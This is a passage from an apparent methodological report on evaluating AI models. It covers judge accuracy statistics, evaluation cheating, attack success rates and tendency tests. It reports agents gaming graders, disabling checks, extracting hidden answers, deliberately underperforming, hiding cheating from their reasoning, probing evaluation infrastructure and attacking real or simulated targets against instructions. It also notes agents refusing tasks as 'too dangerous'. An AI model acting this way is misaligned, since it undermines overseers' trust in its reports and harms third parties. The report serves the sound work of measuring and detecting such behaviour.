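Many laboratories summarise validation in a single number, usually the percentage of cases in which judge and humans agree. That percentage is a poor guide to rare behaviour, since a judge that never flagged anything would agree with people on 92 per cent of these conversations. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

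kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the humans would agree if each kept their own overall rate of flagging but placed the flags at random. The judge that never flags gets a kappa of zero. For more than two raters, Dubois and colleagues mention related measures by Fleiss and Krippendorff.

Kappa can still be higher for the worse judge. In the example, it is 0.70 for the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and 0.75 for the cautious judge, which misses three inventions in ten. Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) reverses the order, with 0.85 for the first judge and 0.69 for the cautious one. A laboratory should therefore publish sensitivity and specificity themselves, with the number of labels used to calculate each.

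### When the correction fails

The correction adds uncertainty because the laboratory only estimates sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that people labelled 100 conversations with an invented policy and 100 without. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the corrected figure of 8.2 per cent a 95 per cent margin of error of about 5.2 percentage points. Ignoring the judge's mistakes, the raw figure of 12 per cent has a margin of 2.0 points. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from specificity, because an estimated 918 of the 1,000 conversations contain no invented policy. If people had labelled 20 conversations with an invented policy and 180 without, the margin would have been about 4.4 points for the same total number of labels. Lee and colleagues propose labelling around ten cases of each type first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to label.

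With too few labels, the formula can give impossible results. The audit of recommendation models estimated specificity on its film catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

The way the laboratory picks conversations to label also affects its estimates of the judge's accuracy. Reviewers often label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, because a random sample would contain few inventions. In the example, 100 flagged conversations would include about 62 real inventions and 38 false alarms, while 100 unflagged ones would include about one invention that the judge missed. A simple count would give a sensitivity of 98 per cent and a specificity of 72 per cent, both badly wrong. The laboratory has to weight the two groups by their real sizes, 120 and 880. Even then, the estimate of sensitivity depends on one or two missed cases.

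Comparisons between models are even easier to get wrong, because a judge's error rates can differ from one model's answers to another's. Reusing the rates measured on one model saves labelling but can rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose that model A invents policies in 8 per cent of conversations and model B in only 6 per cent, but B writes in a style that lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.90. The judge flags 14.8 per cent of B's conversations. A laboratory that corrects this figure with the specificity it measured on A will report 11.5 per cent for B and 8 per cent for A, and will wrongly recommend A.

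Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. He used two judges to grade two small models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. In biology, one judge's J was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, hardly better than guessing, and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Reusing error rates across models made the more accurate model appear less accurate, with apparent confidence. The bias grows in proportion to 1/J, so a weak judge magnifies any difference in how well it grades the two models. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them, though this uses up part of the saving from sharing.

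### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference begins with the human labels and uses the judge to sharpen them. People label a random sample, the judge grades both that sample and a much larger unlabelled set, and the evaluator calculates:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose that people find invented policies in 18 of 200 conversations, or 9 per cent. The judge flags 26 of the same 200, or 13 per cent, and 12 per cent of 5,000 others. The judge's rate is one percentage point higher on the 200 than on the others, so with λ set to 1, the estimate falls from 9 to 8 per cent.

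The method still works if the judge is consistently too strict, because the strictness affects both of the judge's rates and largely cancels out. The judge only needs to agree with people often enough about which conversations are worse. In the refined version, PPI++, the evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the human average. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ intervals contained the true difference between models about as often as they should, even when the judge was weak or treated the two models differently.

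Prediction-powered inference needs a new set of labels for every model, and the labelled sample must resemble the set the laboratory wants to draw a conclusion about. Lee and colleagues show that the method can become biased when the two have a different mix of cases, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction still holds, provided that the judge's error rates depend only on whether the behaviour occurred. For comparing two models, labelling a fresh random sample from each and using PPI++ looks like the safer choice. The Rogan–Gladen correction is useful when the labelled cases have a different mix, for example because people deliberately gathered rare failures.

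### Why a correct score can still be invalid

A test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure even when every answer is graded correctly. The best-known cause is contamination, where a model was trained on benchmark items and scores higher than it would on unseen ones. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping questions or answers private.

Even when the questions are new, an agent can look up the answer during the test. CAISI calls this solution contamination, and found it by searching its old transcripts. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, GPT-5 downloaded a competitor's write-up, searched it for the format of the hidden string, and submitted what it found. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 fetched the newest version of the software it was supposed to repair, which already included the fix. The test environment can also contain the answer, as when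 CAISI left a Cybench solution in a configuration file that agents could open.

Agents can also satisfy the scorer without doing the task, which CAISI calls grader gaming. On one SWE-bench item, o4-mini was supposed to fix a check that failed under certain conditions, but it disabled the check instead. On CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to produce an effect such as an unresponsive server. GPT-4o sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding, and the scorer detected the unresponsive server even though GPT-4o had never used the flaw.

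Other faults make a model look weaker than it is. Most benchmarks count a refusal as a failure, even though it is weak evidence about skill. The refund agent might refuse because a safety filter misclassifies a customer's complaint about a kitchen knife as a threat. Missing tools, timeouts and truncated tool output can also make a model look weaker. Kirgis and colleagues cite analyses in which tool errors account for half or more of failed tasks. If a hosting company cuts long inputs, the laboratory may blame the model for the information the agent lost.

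The clues that reveal a test to a model are sometimes accidental. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and Dubois and colleagues report that its designers learned only afterwards that error messages had revealed a file path containing the word "benchmark". Recognising a test can lead a model to score lower as well as behave better. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and so should answer some wrongly.

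A search for "test" or "scenario" doesn't count such remarks reliably, because it also finds ordinary programming talk. Dubois and colleagues therefore supply a judge-based scanner that returns yes, no or unsure, lists the suspicious details and records whether the remark appeared only in the model's reasoning. They suggest comparing the rate in tests with the rate in real use, and they list the best way to detect awareness among their open questions. A laboratory that can read a model's full reasoning will find more remarks than one that sees only its answers, so their rates aren't comparable. A remark also doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour. To check that, the laboratory would have to remove the clue, run the same items again and compare the results.

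### Reviewing transcripts

These problems leave traces in the transcript, but a long agent run can fill hundreds of pages. Dubois and colleagues therefore combine reading with scanners, which are programs that search transcripts for a pattern. Text searches work for standard error messages such as "command not found". Judges look for patterns that vary in wording. Their guide's seven steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, turn the question into specific signals, build a scanner, validate it against human labels, and use the results.

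The guide's worked example began with a Cybench result that seemed too low. The team read some of the failed runs and found that agents had called steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found only some of these refusals, because models phrased them in many ways. The team then wrote a judge-based scanner that sorted transcripts into no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. On 400 labelled samples, its F1 score for detecting whether a refusal occurred was 0.998 out of 1. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

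While reviewing those results, the team noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was impossible, so it widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this behavior. The near-perfect score therefore measured how well the scanner followed an incomplete rubric. One of the researchers also supplied the labels, so the score is probably higher than an outside check would produce.

According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the reviewer models in the first version of its cheating scanner flagged anything even slightly suspicious, such as every internet search. Staff then read the flagged passages and tightened the rubric. Telling the reviewer models the intended solution made them much more reliable, because they could then detect when an agent had solved a task in another way. CAISI uses several reviewer models and looks more closely when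 they disagree.

Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports the share of CAISI's transcripts in which an agent succeeded by cheating. It was 0.3 per cent on Cybench and 4.8 per cent on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, agents succeeded by looking up newer code in 0.1 per cent of transcripts and by gaming the tests in 0.2 per cent. Staff confirmed each case, but the scanner may have missed others, so these figures are lower bounds.

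The averages also hide differences between models. Of the five models tested on SWE-bench Verified, only o4-mini gamed the tests, in five of its 498 tasks (1 per cent). One percentage point may decide a close ranking. Failed attempts were much more common than successes. On Cybench, every model tried to guess a flag at least once, and none succeeded.

UK AISI counts attempts to cheat. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation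 infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

Reading the transcript is a more reliable way to detect cheating than asking the model. The models in UK AISI's experiments described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, even when asked directly. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating actions, since the model controls when it reasons at length. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40 per cent of its cases. UK AISI reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes a successful cheat, though it could have missed cheating that it didn't recognise.

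Using judges to read transcripts may bring back the errors that transcript review was supposed to remove. Kirgis and colleagues partly concede this, but argue that spotting a specific behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than completing the task. Their airline study also shows that final scores can miss differences that would matter to a retailer choosing a model for its refund agent. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores for solving a task five times out of five. Yet on tasks in which the customer pressed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

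### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the treatment of cheating mattered most. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

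| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The choice also changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

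The same runs can produce very different results depending on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five successes by cheating. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent if the evaluator discards those five runs, and 70 per cent if they count as successes. The time horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent, so this task falls within the model's horizon only if cheating counts as success.

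If the loophole had been closed, the model would have had to attempt those five runs honestly, and it could have solved anywhere from none to all of them. The true rate for these ten attempts therefore lies between 20 and 70 per cent, provided that the evaluator has found all the cheating. An evaluator who discards the five runs is assuming that the model would have solved 40 per cent of them, as it did with the others. That assumption is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. In METR's test, discarding such runs also left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval was so wide.

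The highest figure counts shortcuts as successes. Kirgis and colleagues object that a benchmark should predict how an agent will do elsewhere, and a success that depends on a flaw in the test software may not survive a small change to the set-up. Extracting the hidden answer does show skill at attacking software, but the tasks were not meant to measure that skill.

METR treats none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion is plausible but less independent than METR's own measurement would have been, because the scores came from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

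The cheating rate may depend on the test. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect it. In UK AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs, less often than GPT-5.4.

### What a rule for invalid runs would have to settle

A standard rule would need one definition of cheating. CAISI's definition requires the model to solve the task in a way that undermines the measurement. UK AISI's definition covers any forbidden or out-of-scope action taken as a shortcut, whether or not it succeeds. METR's definition covers behaviour that improves the result by exploiting bugs or using disallowed strategies. If an agent searches the web for a hidden string and finds nothing, UK AISI can count the run as cheating, but CAISI's table of successful cheating will leave it out. This is one reason UK AISI's figures of 7.8 to 14.1 per cent are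 not comparable with CAISI's 0.1 to 4.8 per cent.

Prompts also have to state the rules. CAISI found that its CVE-Bench prompt did not include an instruction to use the specified flaw, and that another instruction, against looking up "any additional information", was broader than intended. It has rewritten both. CAISI had also been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and learned this only from transcripts they had published. It now runs coding tests offline and, in cyber tests, allows models to install software and visit a list of approved websites. If each benchmark came with a list of what models may and may not do, laboratories would at least apply the same restrictions.

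Laboratories would then have to handle invalid runs the same way. CAISI suggests discarding them when cheating is rare and failing them automatically when it is common. Without a fixed boundary between rare and common, two laboratories could follow this advice and score the same runs differently. A better rule for capability tests might be to close the loophole and rerun the affected items for every model. Where that is impossible, the laboratory could publish two scores, one counting cheating as failure and the other counting it as success, so that readers can see how much the choice changes the result.

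Evaluators should repeat a run that failed because a server timed out, with the same limit on repeats for every model. They should count refusals in the score when the test concerns ordinary use, but report them separately when it measures maximum capability. Runs in which a model remarks that it is being tested are harder to handle, because discarding them would still leave the runs in which the model noticed but didn't say so.

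The rule would also have to cover how laboratories detect cheating. Under METR's standard method, a laboratory with a better scanner finds more cheating and therefore gives the same model a lower score. Each laboratory would need to state its scanner's sensitivity and specificity, measured on transcripts that include the kinds of cheating found in that test. Before the test, it would also need to set a maximum share of invalid runs, above which it would publish no headline figure. An evaluator who sets this limit after seeing the results can choose, perhaps unintentionally, one that lets them publish a figure they like.

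## Measuring unsafe behaviour

Reports on AI safety often treat as one three quantities that need different tests. Hazardous capability is a model's ability to help cause serious harm, such as by breaking into a company's network, when it performs at its best with no safeguards restricting it. Safeguard resistance is how well a system's refusals, filters and monitoring withstand attempts at misuse. Tendency, also called propensity, is how often a model does something harmful that nobody asked for.

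The refund agent's model might have the capability to write a program that copies card numbers out of the retailer's database. If the agent refuses when a fraudster asks for the program, its safeguards have worked. But it might still open another customer's account unprompted, because that is the quickest way to finish a difficult refund. A better filter for fraudulent requests would not prevent this, because there is no fraudulent request to block.

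*Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, separates the model's hacking ability from two dangers that safeguards must cover: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised action. It concludes that the hacking ability meets the company's "critical" threshold.

| Quantity | What goes in | What evaluators score | What the number supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous capability | Hard tasks from a dangerous field, with safeguards off | Whether the model, or a person using it, completes the task | What somebody with the same tools, time and money could get from the model |
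| Safeguard resistance | Harmful requests, with safeguards on | Whether the system gives a forbidden answer within a stated number of attempts | How hard the system is to misuse for one type of attacker |
| Tendency | Legitimate tasks in which the model could overstep its instructions | Whether it oversteps them unprompted | How often the model oversteps in situations like these |

### Capability on a simulated network

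*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three ways to test whether a model could help someone do serious harm: automated tests, red-teaming by experts, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people. Results from tests without safeguards matter most for open-weight models, because anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

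UK AISI's Zero Energy, from December 2026, is an automated test of hacking ability. It simulates the network of a fictional research company, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Each run is scored only on whether the model gains administrative control of the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

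The test conditions limit the conclusions these scores support. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off, the network had automated protection but nobody responding to alarms, and one Windows security feature was disabled because it did not work well in the simulation. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended. The result is good evidence that both Astra models can take over a small, hardened network without human help once they have a foothold and if no defender intervenes, but much weaker evidence about what they could do against a bank with a security team.

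Evaluators can conclude less from GPT-5.6 Sol's failure than from the other models' success, because the model might have succeeded with a better scaffold or a larger budget. UK AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes the capability it measures. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

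Evaluators also have to decide how to combine repeated runs. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59 per cent across ten long hacking scenarios, but succeeded at least once in nine of them. As with pass@3, success in at least one run matters more if the attacker can retry. Zhang wants evaluators to describe the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test. Money may not be much of an obstacle here, since the median Zero Energy run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

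### An uplift trial with 153 novices

A model can attack a simulated network by itself, but in biology a person has to do the laboratory work. An uplift trial therefore compares people who have a model with people who have only ordinary resources.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 77 novices access to language models and had 76 others rely on the internet. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people in the language-model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed it.

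This result does not rule out that the models helped. The language-model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded, the interval corresponds to a success rate of about 1.6 to 17 per cent with a model. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting novices' success by three quarters or more than doubling it. The interval is wide because only nine people finished the sequence. Two more successes in the language-model group would have put it ahead, at 7.8 per cent. By a standard sample-size calculation, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

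The results for individual tasks are weak evidence of uplift. The language-model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. Among those who stayed for the whole study, 80 per cent of the language-model group succeeded at cell culture, against 63 per cent of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less trustworthy than the main one, because people who drop out may differ from those who stay, and because testing several tasks raises the chance of a significant result by luck. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence about the generation that solved Zero Energy.

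### Hazard categories and refusal tests

A test of safeguards starts from hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm or invasion of privacy, and a rule for what counts as a forbidden answer in each. In a refusal test, evaluators send plain harmful requests and count how many the system refuses. In an adversarial test, they also try to get past the safeguards.

The requests used to measure unsafe behaviour must be harmful in the sense the rule intends. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, where models complied with 31 to 52 per cent of them at the first attempt. One request in the adult-content category asked how adult content creators manage their online presence, which the companies' policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading. Complying with the ten requests about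 political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. If answers to the other nine count as unsafe, a system can appear less safe partly because it is useful.

A system that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, so evaluators also need to include harmless requests on similar subjects. For the refund agent, these might include the kitchen-knife complaint that a filter mistakes for a threat.

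A model's score also depends on how evaluators access it. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions about bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant through ChatGPT's website and through OpenAI's programming interface, three times each, with and without web search. The model often answered a question through one route that it refused through the other, so a developer who tests through the programming interface cannot assume that the refusal rate will be the same on the website. The questions did not ask for harmful help, and the gap for dangerous requests could be larger or smaller.

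### AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chat systems from MLCommons, a consortium with more than 125 member organisations. It addresses some of these problems by having one organisation control the whole procedure. An assessment standard defines the hazards, the kinds of user the test imitates, and the rules for judging answers. For each language, writers have produced more than 24,000 prompts that resemble typical chatbot use. Half are public and half are secret, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*.

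In the official test, a cloud service sends the secret prompts to the system one at a time and collects the answers. A private evaluator, which combines several models, then classifies each answer as acceptable or as violating the standard. The system receives an overall grade and a grade for each hazard, based on comparison with reference systems.

Developers can prepare with the 12,000 public prompts, using first an open-source evaluator and then the private one. A demonstration version has 1,200 prompts. Only results from the official test may appear under the MLCommons name, so a company cannot publish the best of its practice results as a grade.

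Secret prompts make it hard to train a model on the answers, and a shared evaluator removes one of the main reasons why laboratories disagree. But this arrangement also prevents outsiders from rerunning the official test on their own machines or checking how often the evaluator errs on a particular model's answers. Secrecy gives only partial protection. MLCommons expects practice results to match official ones closely, so a developer who tunes a model on the public half of the prompts will probably raise its grade on the secret half too. That improvement is real for prompts of this kind but may not extend to differently worded ones.

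A relative grade depends on the reference system as well as the system being tested. Suppose a reference system gives violating answers to 2 per cent of 12,000 prompts and another system to 1 per cent. The second system has half the reference's violation rate, but it has still given 120 violating answers. If MLCommons later adopted a reference system with a rate of 0.5 per cent, the same system would have twice the reference's rate without having changed. A published grade therefore needs to include the benchmark's version and, preferably, the underlying percentage.

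MLCommons acknowledges that the evaluator's judgements are uncertain and that the test covers only single exchanges. The test does not cover users who keep asking or who build up to a request over many messages, or agents that misuse a tool while giving a harmless answer.

### Red-team tools and red teams

Tools for adversarial testing cover some of what AILuminate leaves out. NVIDIA's garak works like a vulnerability scanner. It sends a model sets of prepared tests, runs detectors on the answers, and reports the failures by type. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit that red teams use to build their own tests, including long conversations, and to store and score the results. A garak scan is easier to repeat if the laboratory records the version and the tests it selected. PyRIT can be tailored more closely to one product, but this makes different teams' results harder to compare.

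Human experts can find weaknesses that no prepared test covers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that specialists at CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. They first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but later worked out a way to exploit them that succeeded about 50 per cent of the time.

That percentage describes how well one discovered attack worked, not the share of all possible attacks that would succeed. A team that finds nothing in two weeks has not shown that that share is zero. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that much red-teaming is never meant to produce a measurement, and is valuable because it finds examples that a developer can fix.

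### Attack success rates and attempt budgets

When evaluators want a number, they usually report an attack success rate. This is normally the share of harmful goals that testers achieved, not the share of attempts that worked. If testers may try each request 100 times, the request counts as a success even if only one answer violates the rules.

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

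success within K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt to elicit unsafe behaviour has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6 per cent within 10 attempts and 63.4 per cent within 100. Two laboratories could publish those figures for the same system, and a reader who didn't know how many attempts each had made would think that one had tested a far less safe system.

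Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own method and 31 per cent for a competing one. These rates are not directly comparable, because the first method had 392 chances at each request and the second had one final answer. With 392 independent chances, even a method that works 1 per cent of the time would succeed at least once on 98 per cent of requests.

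An average success rate isn't enough to convert results from one attempt budget to another with the formula, because success rates can vary between requests. Suppose testers have 100 requests, with an average success rate of 1 per cent per attempt. If every request has a 1 per cent chance, they will succeed on about 63 of them with 100 attempts at each. If one request always works and the other 99 never do, they will succeed on only one, however often they try.

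Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they changed the temperature of two Llama 2 models. Except at the highest temperatures, the success rate for a single attempt stayed at around 20 per cent. The rate for 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests went from having almost no chance of success to having a small one. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true when attackers adapt after each failure. To measure the rate for 100 attempts, a laboratory has to make 100 attempts, and it should log each one so that others can calculate the rates for fewer attempts.

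Repeated attempts also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, then with 100 attempts per request it will flag at least one answer for 63.4 per cent of requests, even if the system never fails. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. With one attempt at each, none succeeded by any of the study's scoring methods. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 50 per cent when scored by a judge model and 100 per cent when scored by a program that only checked for refusal phrases. Some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, and nobody had validated the judge on them, so the true rate could well be below 50 per cent. The experiment still shows that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

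The scoring rule can move an attack method from first place to last. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight methods on three small open models. One method had the highest success rate, 96.0 per cent, when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. Its rate fell to 2.7 per cent, the lowest of the eight, when a judge model also assessed whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers inspected 50 of that method's answers from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request.

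The judge model's criteria came from StrongREJECT. That benchmark and HarmBench, both from 2024, were early attempts to give laboratories common tests of safeguards. StrongREJECT scores a refusal as 0 and any other answer as (s + c − 2) / 8, where s and c are marks from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. This scoring rule is still used, although the benchmark itself is now less important. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that the two benchmarks standardised important parts of safety testing but that organisations still use different attackers, attempt budgets and judges.

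Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which rules out comparing a rate based on one attempt with a rate based on 392. They must also measure those quantities accurately, which requires suitable requests and a judge whose error rates are known for each system. A judge with the same overall accuracy on two systems can still make equal rates look different. In their example, both systems fail on half of the requests, but a judge with 80 per cent accuracy on each reports 60 per cent for one and 46 per cent for the other.

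The right number of attempts to test depends on the attacker. A company that closes an account after five suspicious requests can reasonably measure how often attacks succeed within five attempts, if opening another account is difficult. For a model that attackers can run on their own computers, even 100 attempts is low. Publishing the success rate at 1, 10 and 100 attempts would cover both cases, but Nguyen and colleagues add that the same number of attempts can require very different amounts of computation, so evaluators should report the computation used alongside the rate.

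### Simulated environments and Petri

In a tendency test, evaluators give the model a legitimate task in a setting where it could do harm, and watch whether it does so without being attacked. Running such tests with real tools is dangerous, as UK AISI discovered by accident in a cyber test with internet access. UK AISI reports that in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, across several models, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

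Automated auditing tools such as Petri, first released in 2025, use a language model, called the auditor, to simulate the environment of the model under test. The evaluator writes a description of a scenario, called a seed. When the model under test issues a command or sends a message, the auditor makes up the output or the reply. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try another approach. Judges grade the finished transcripts. Because the commands never run, evaluators can try hundreds of scenarios at little risk.

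But a simulated environment is only as convincing as the auditor model can make it. If the auditor gives a file one size in its first reply and another in its tenth, the tested model may realise that the environment is simulated. Two laboratories that use the same seeds but different auditor models are also running somewhat different tests.

### The simulation of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, UK AISI used an internal version of Petri to test whether OpenAI's models would repeat the kind of behaviour seen in the real incidents. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, which a model wrote with guidance on what was likely to provoke the behaviour. Each scenario placed the tested model partway through a difficult hacking challenge. A summary of earlier work showed that every attempt had failed,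 and internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. The instructions named the permitted targets, which did not include the public internet. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Claude Opus 5 was the main auditor.

UK AISI measured how far each model went towards a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use. GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios, never reached it. The article calls these completed attacks, but the last stage also includes runs in which the simulated owner of the software blocked the malicious code. Some other runs ran out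 of budget at an earlier stage, so a longer test might have produced higher figures.

The rates depend heavily on the instructions. For the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early tests, the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Runs that reached the last stage fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore came from how Astra read an incomplete rule, which suggests that anyone writing instructions could easily reduce it by stating the limits explicitly. The four runs that still reached the last stage are more worrying, because the rule was explicit.

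The harness's default reply mattered too. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. Inspect's built-in agent always sent its standard automated reply, an instruction to proceed using its "best judgement". In 44 per cent of runs, Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automated. A laboratory whose harness replied "no" could get a much lower rate from the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, so the wording of the reply could affect only Astra's score.

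Souly and colleagues regard simulation awareness as the main limitation. Astra correctly pointed out some errors in the simulated environment and sometimes used them to justify an attack. It did so more often than the older models, which may explain part of its higher rate. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the errors it claimed to find did not exist. For example, it called a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters. The researchers add that Astra broke its instructions whether or not the targets were real. That argument is sound for measuring obedience to a rule, but it remains unclear how far to discount the 29.2 per cent when predicting attacks on real software.

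A count of zero can be just as hard to interpret. In an earlier test, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by four models working as coding assistants on safety research. They confirmed no cases, but two of the models often refused to take part. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it covertly, so evaluators should report how many runs gave the model that chance.

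### Why OpenAI found the opposite

Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests, however. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get round controls in tests of web browsing and office work.

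Both sets of results can be right, because they cover different situations. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to break a rule, whereas UK AISI built scenarios in which the permitted routes had all failed. Suppose Astra oversteps in 1 in 1,000 ordinary tasks and Sol in 2 in 1,000, and both behave as UK AISI found when stuck in a hacking challenge. Astra would then have the lower overall rate as long as fewer than about 1 task in 230 was such a challenge. On this evidence, a company that wants help with routine programming could reasonably prefer Astra, while one that runs security tests with the same safeguards off could reasonably prefer Sol.

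## Measuring reliability

Suppose two agents each complete 50 per cent of a retailer's test tasks. The first always succeeds on the same half and fails on the rest. The second has an even chance of success each time it attempts any task. The retailer could give the first agent the tasks it can do and send the rest to human clerks, but it couldn't safely give the second agent any task. Evaluators can't distinguish the two agents by running each task only once, so they have to repeat the tasks to measure reliability.

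### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

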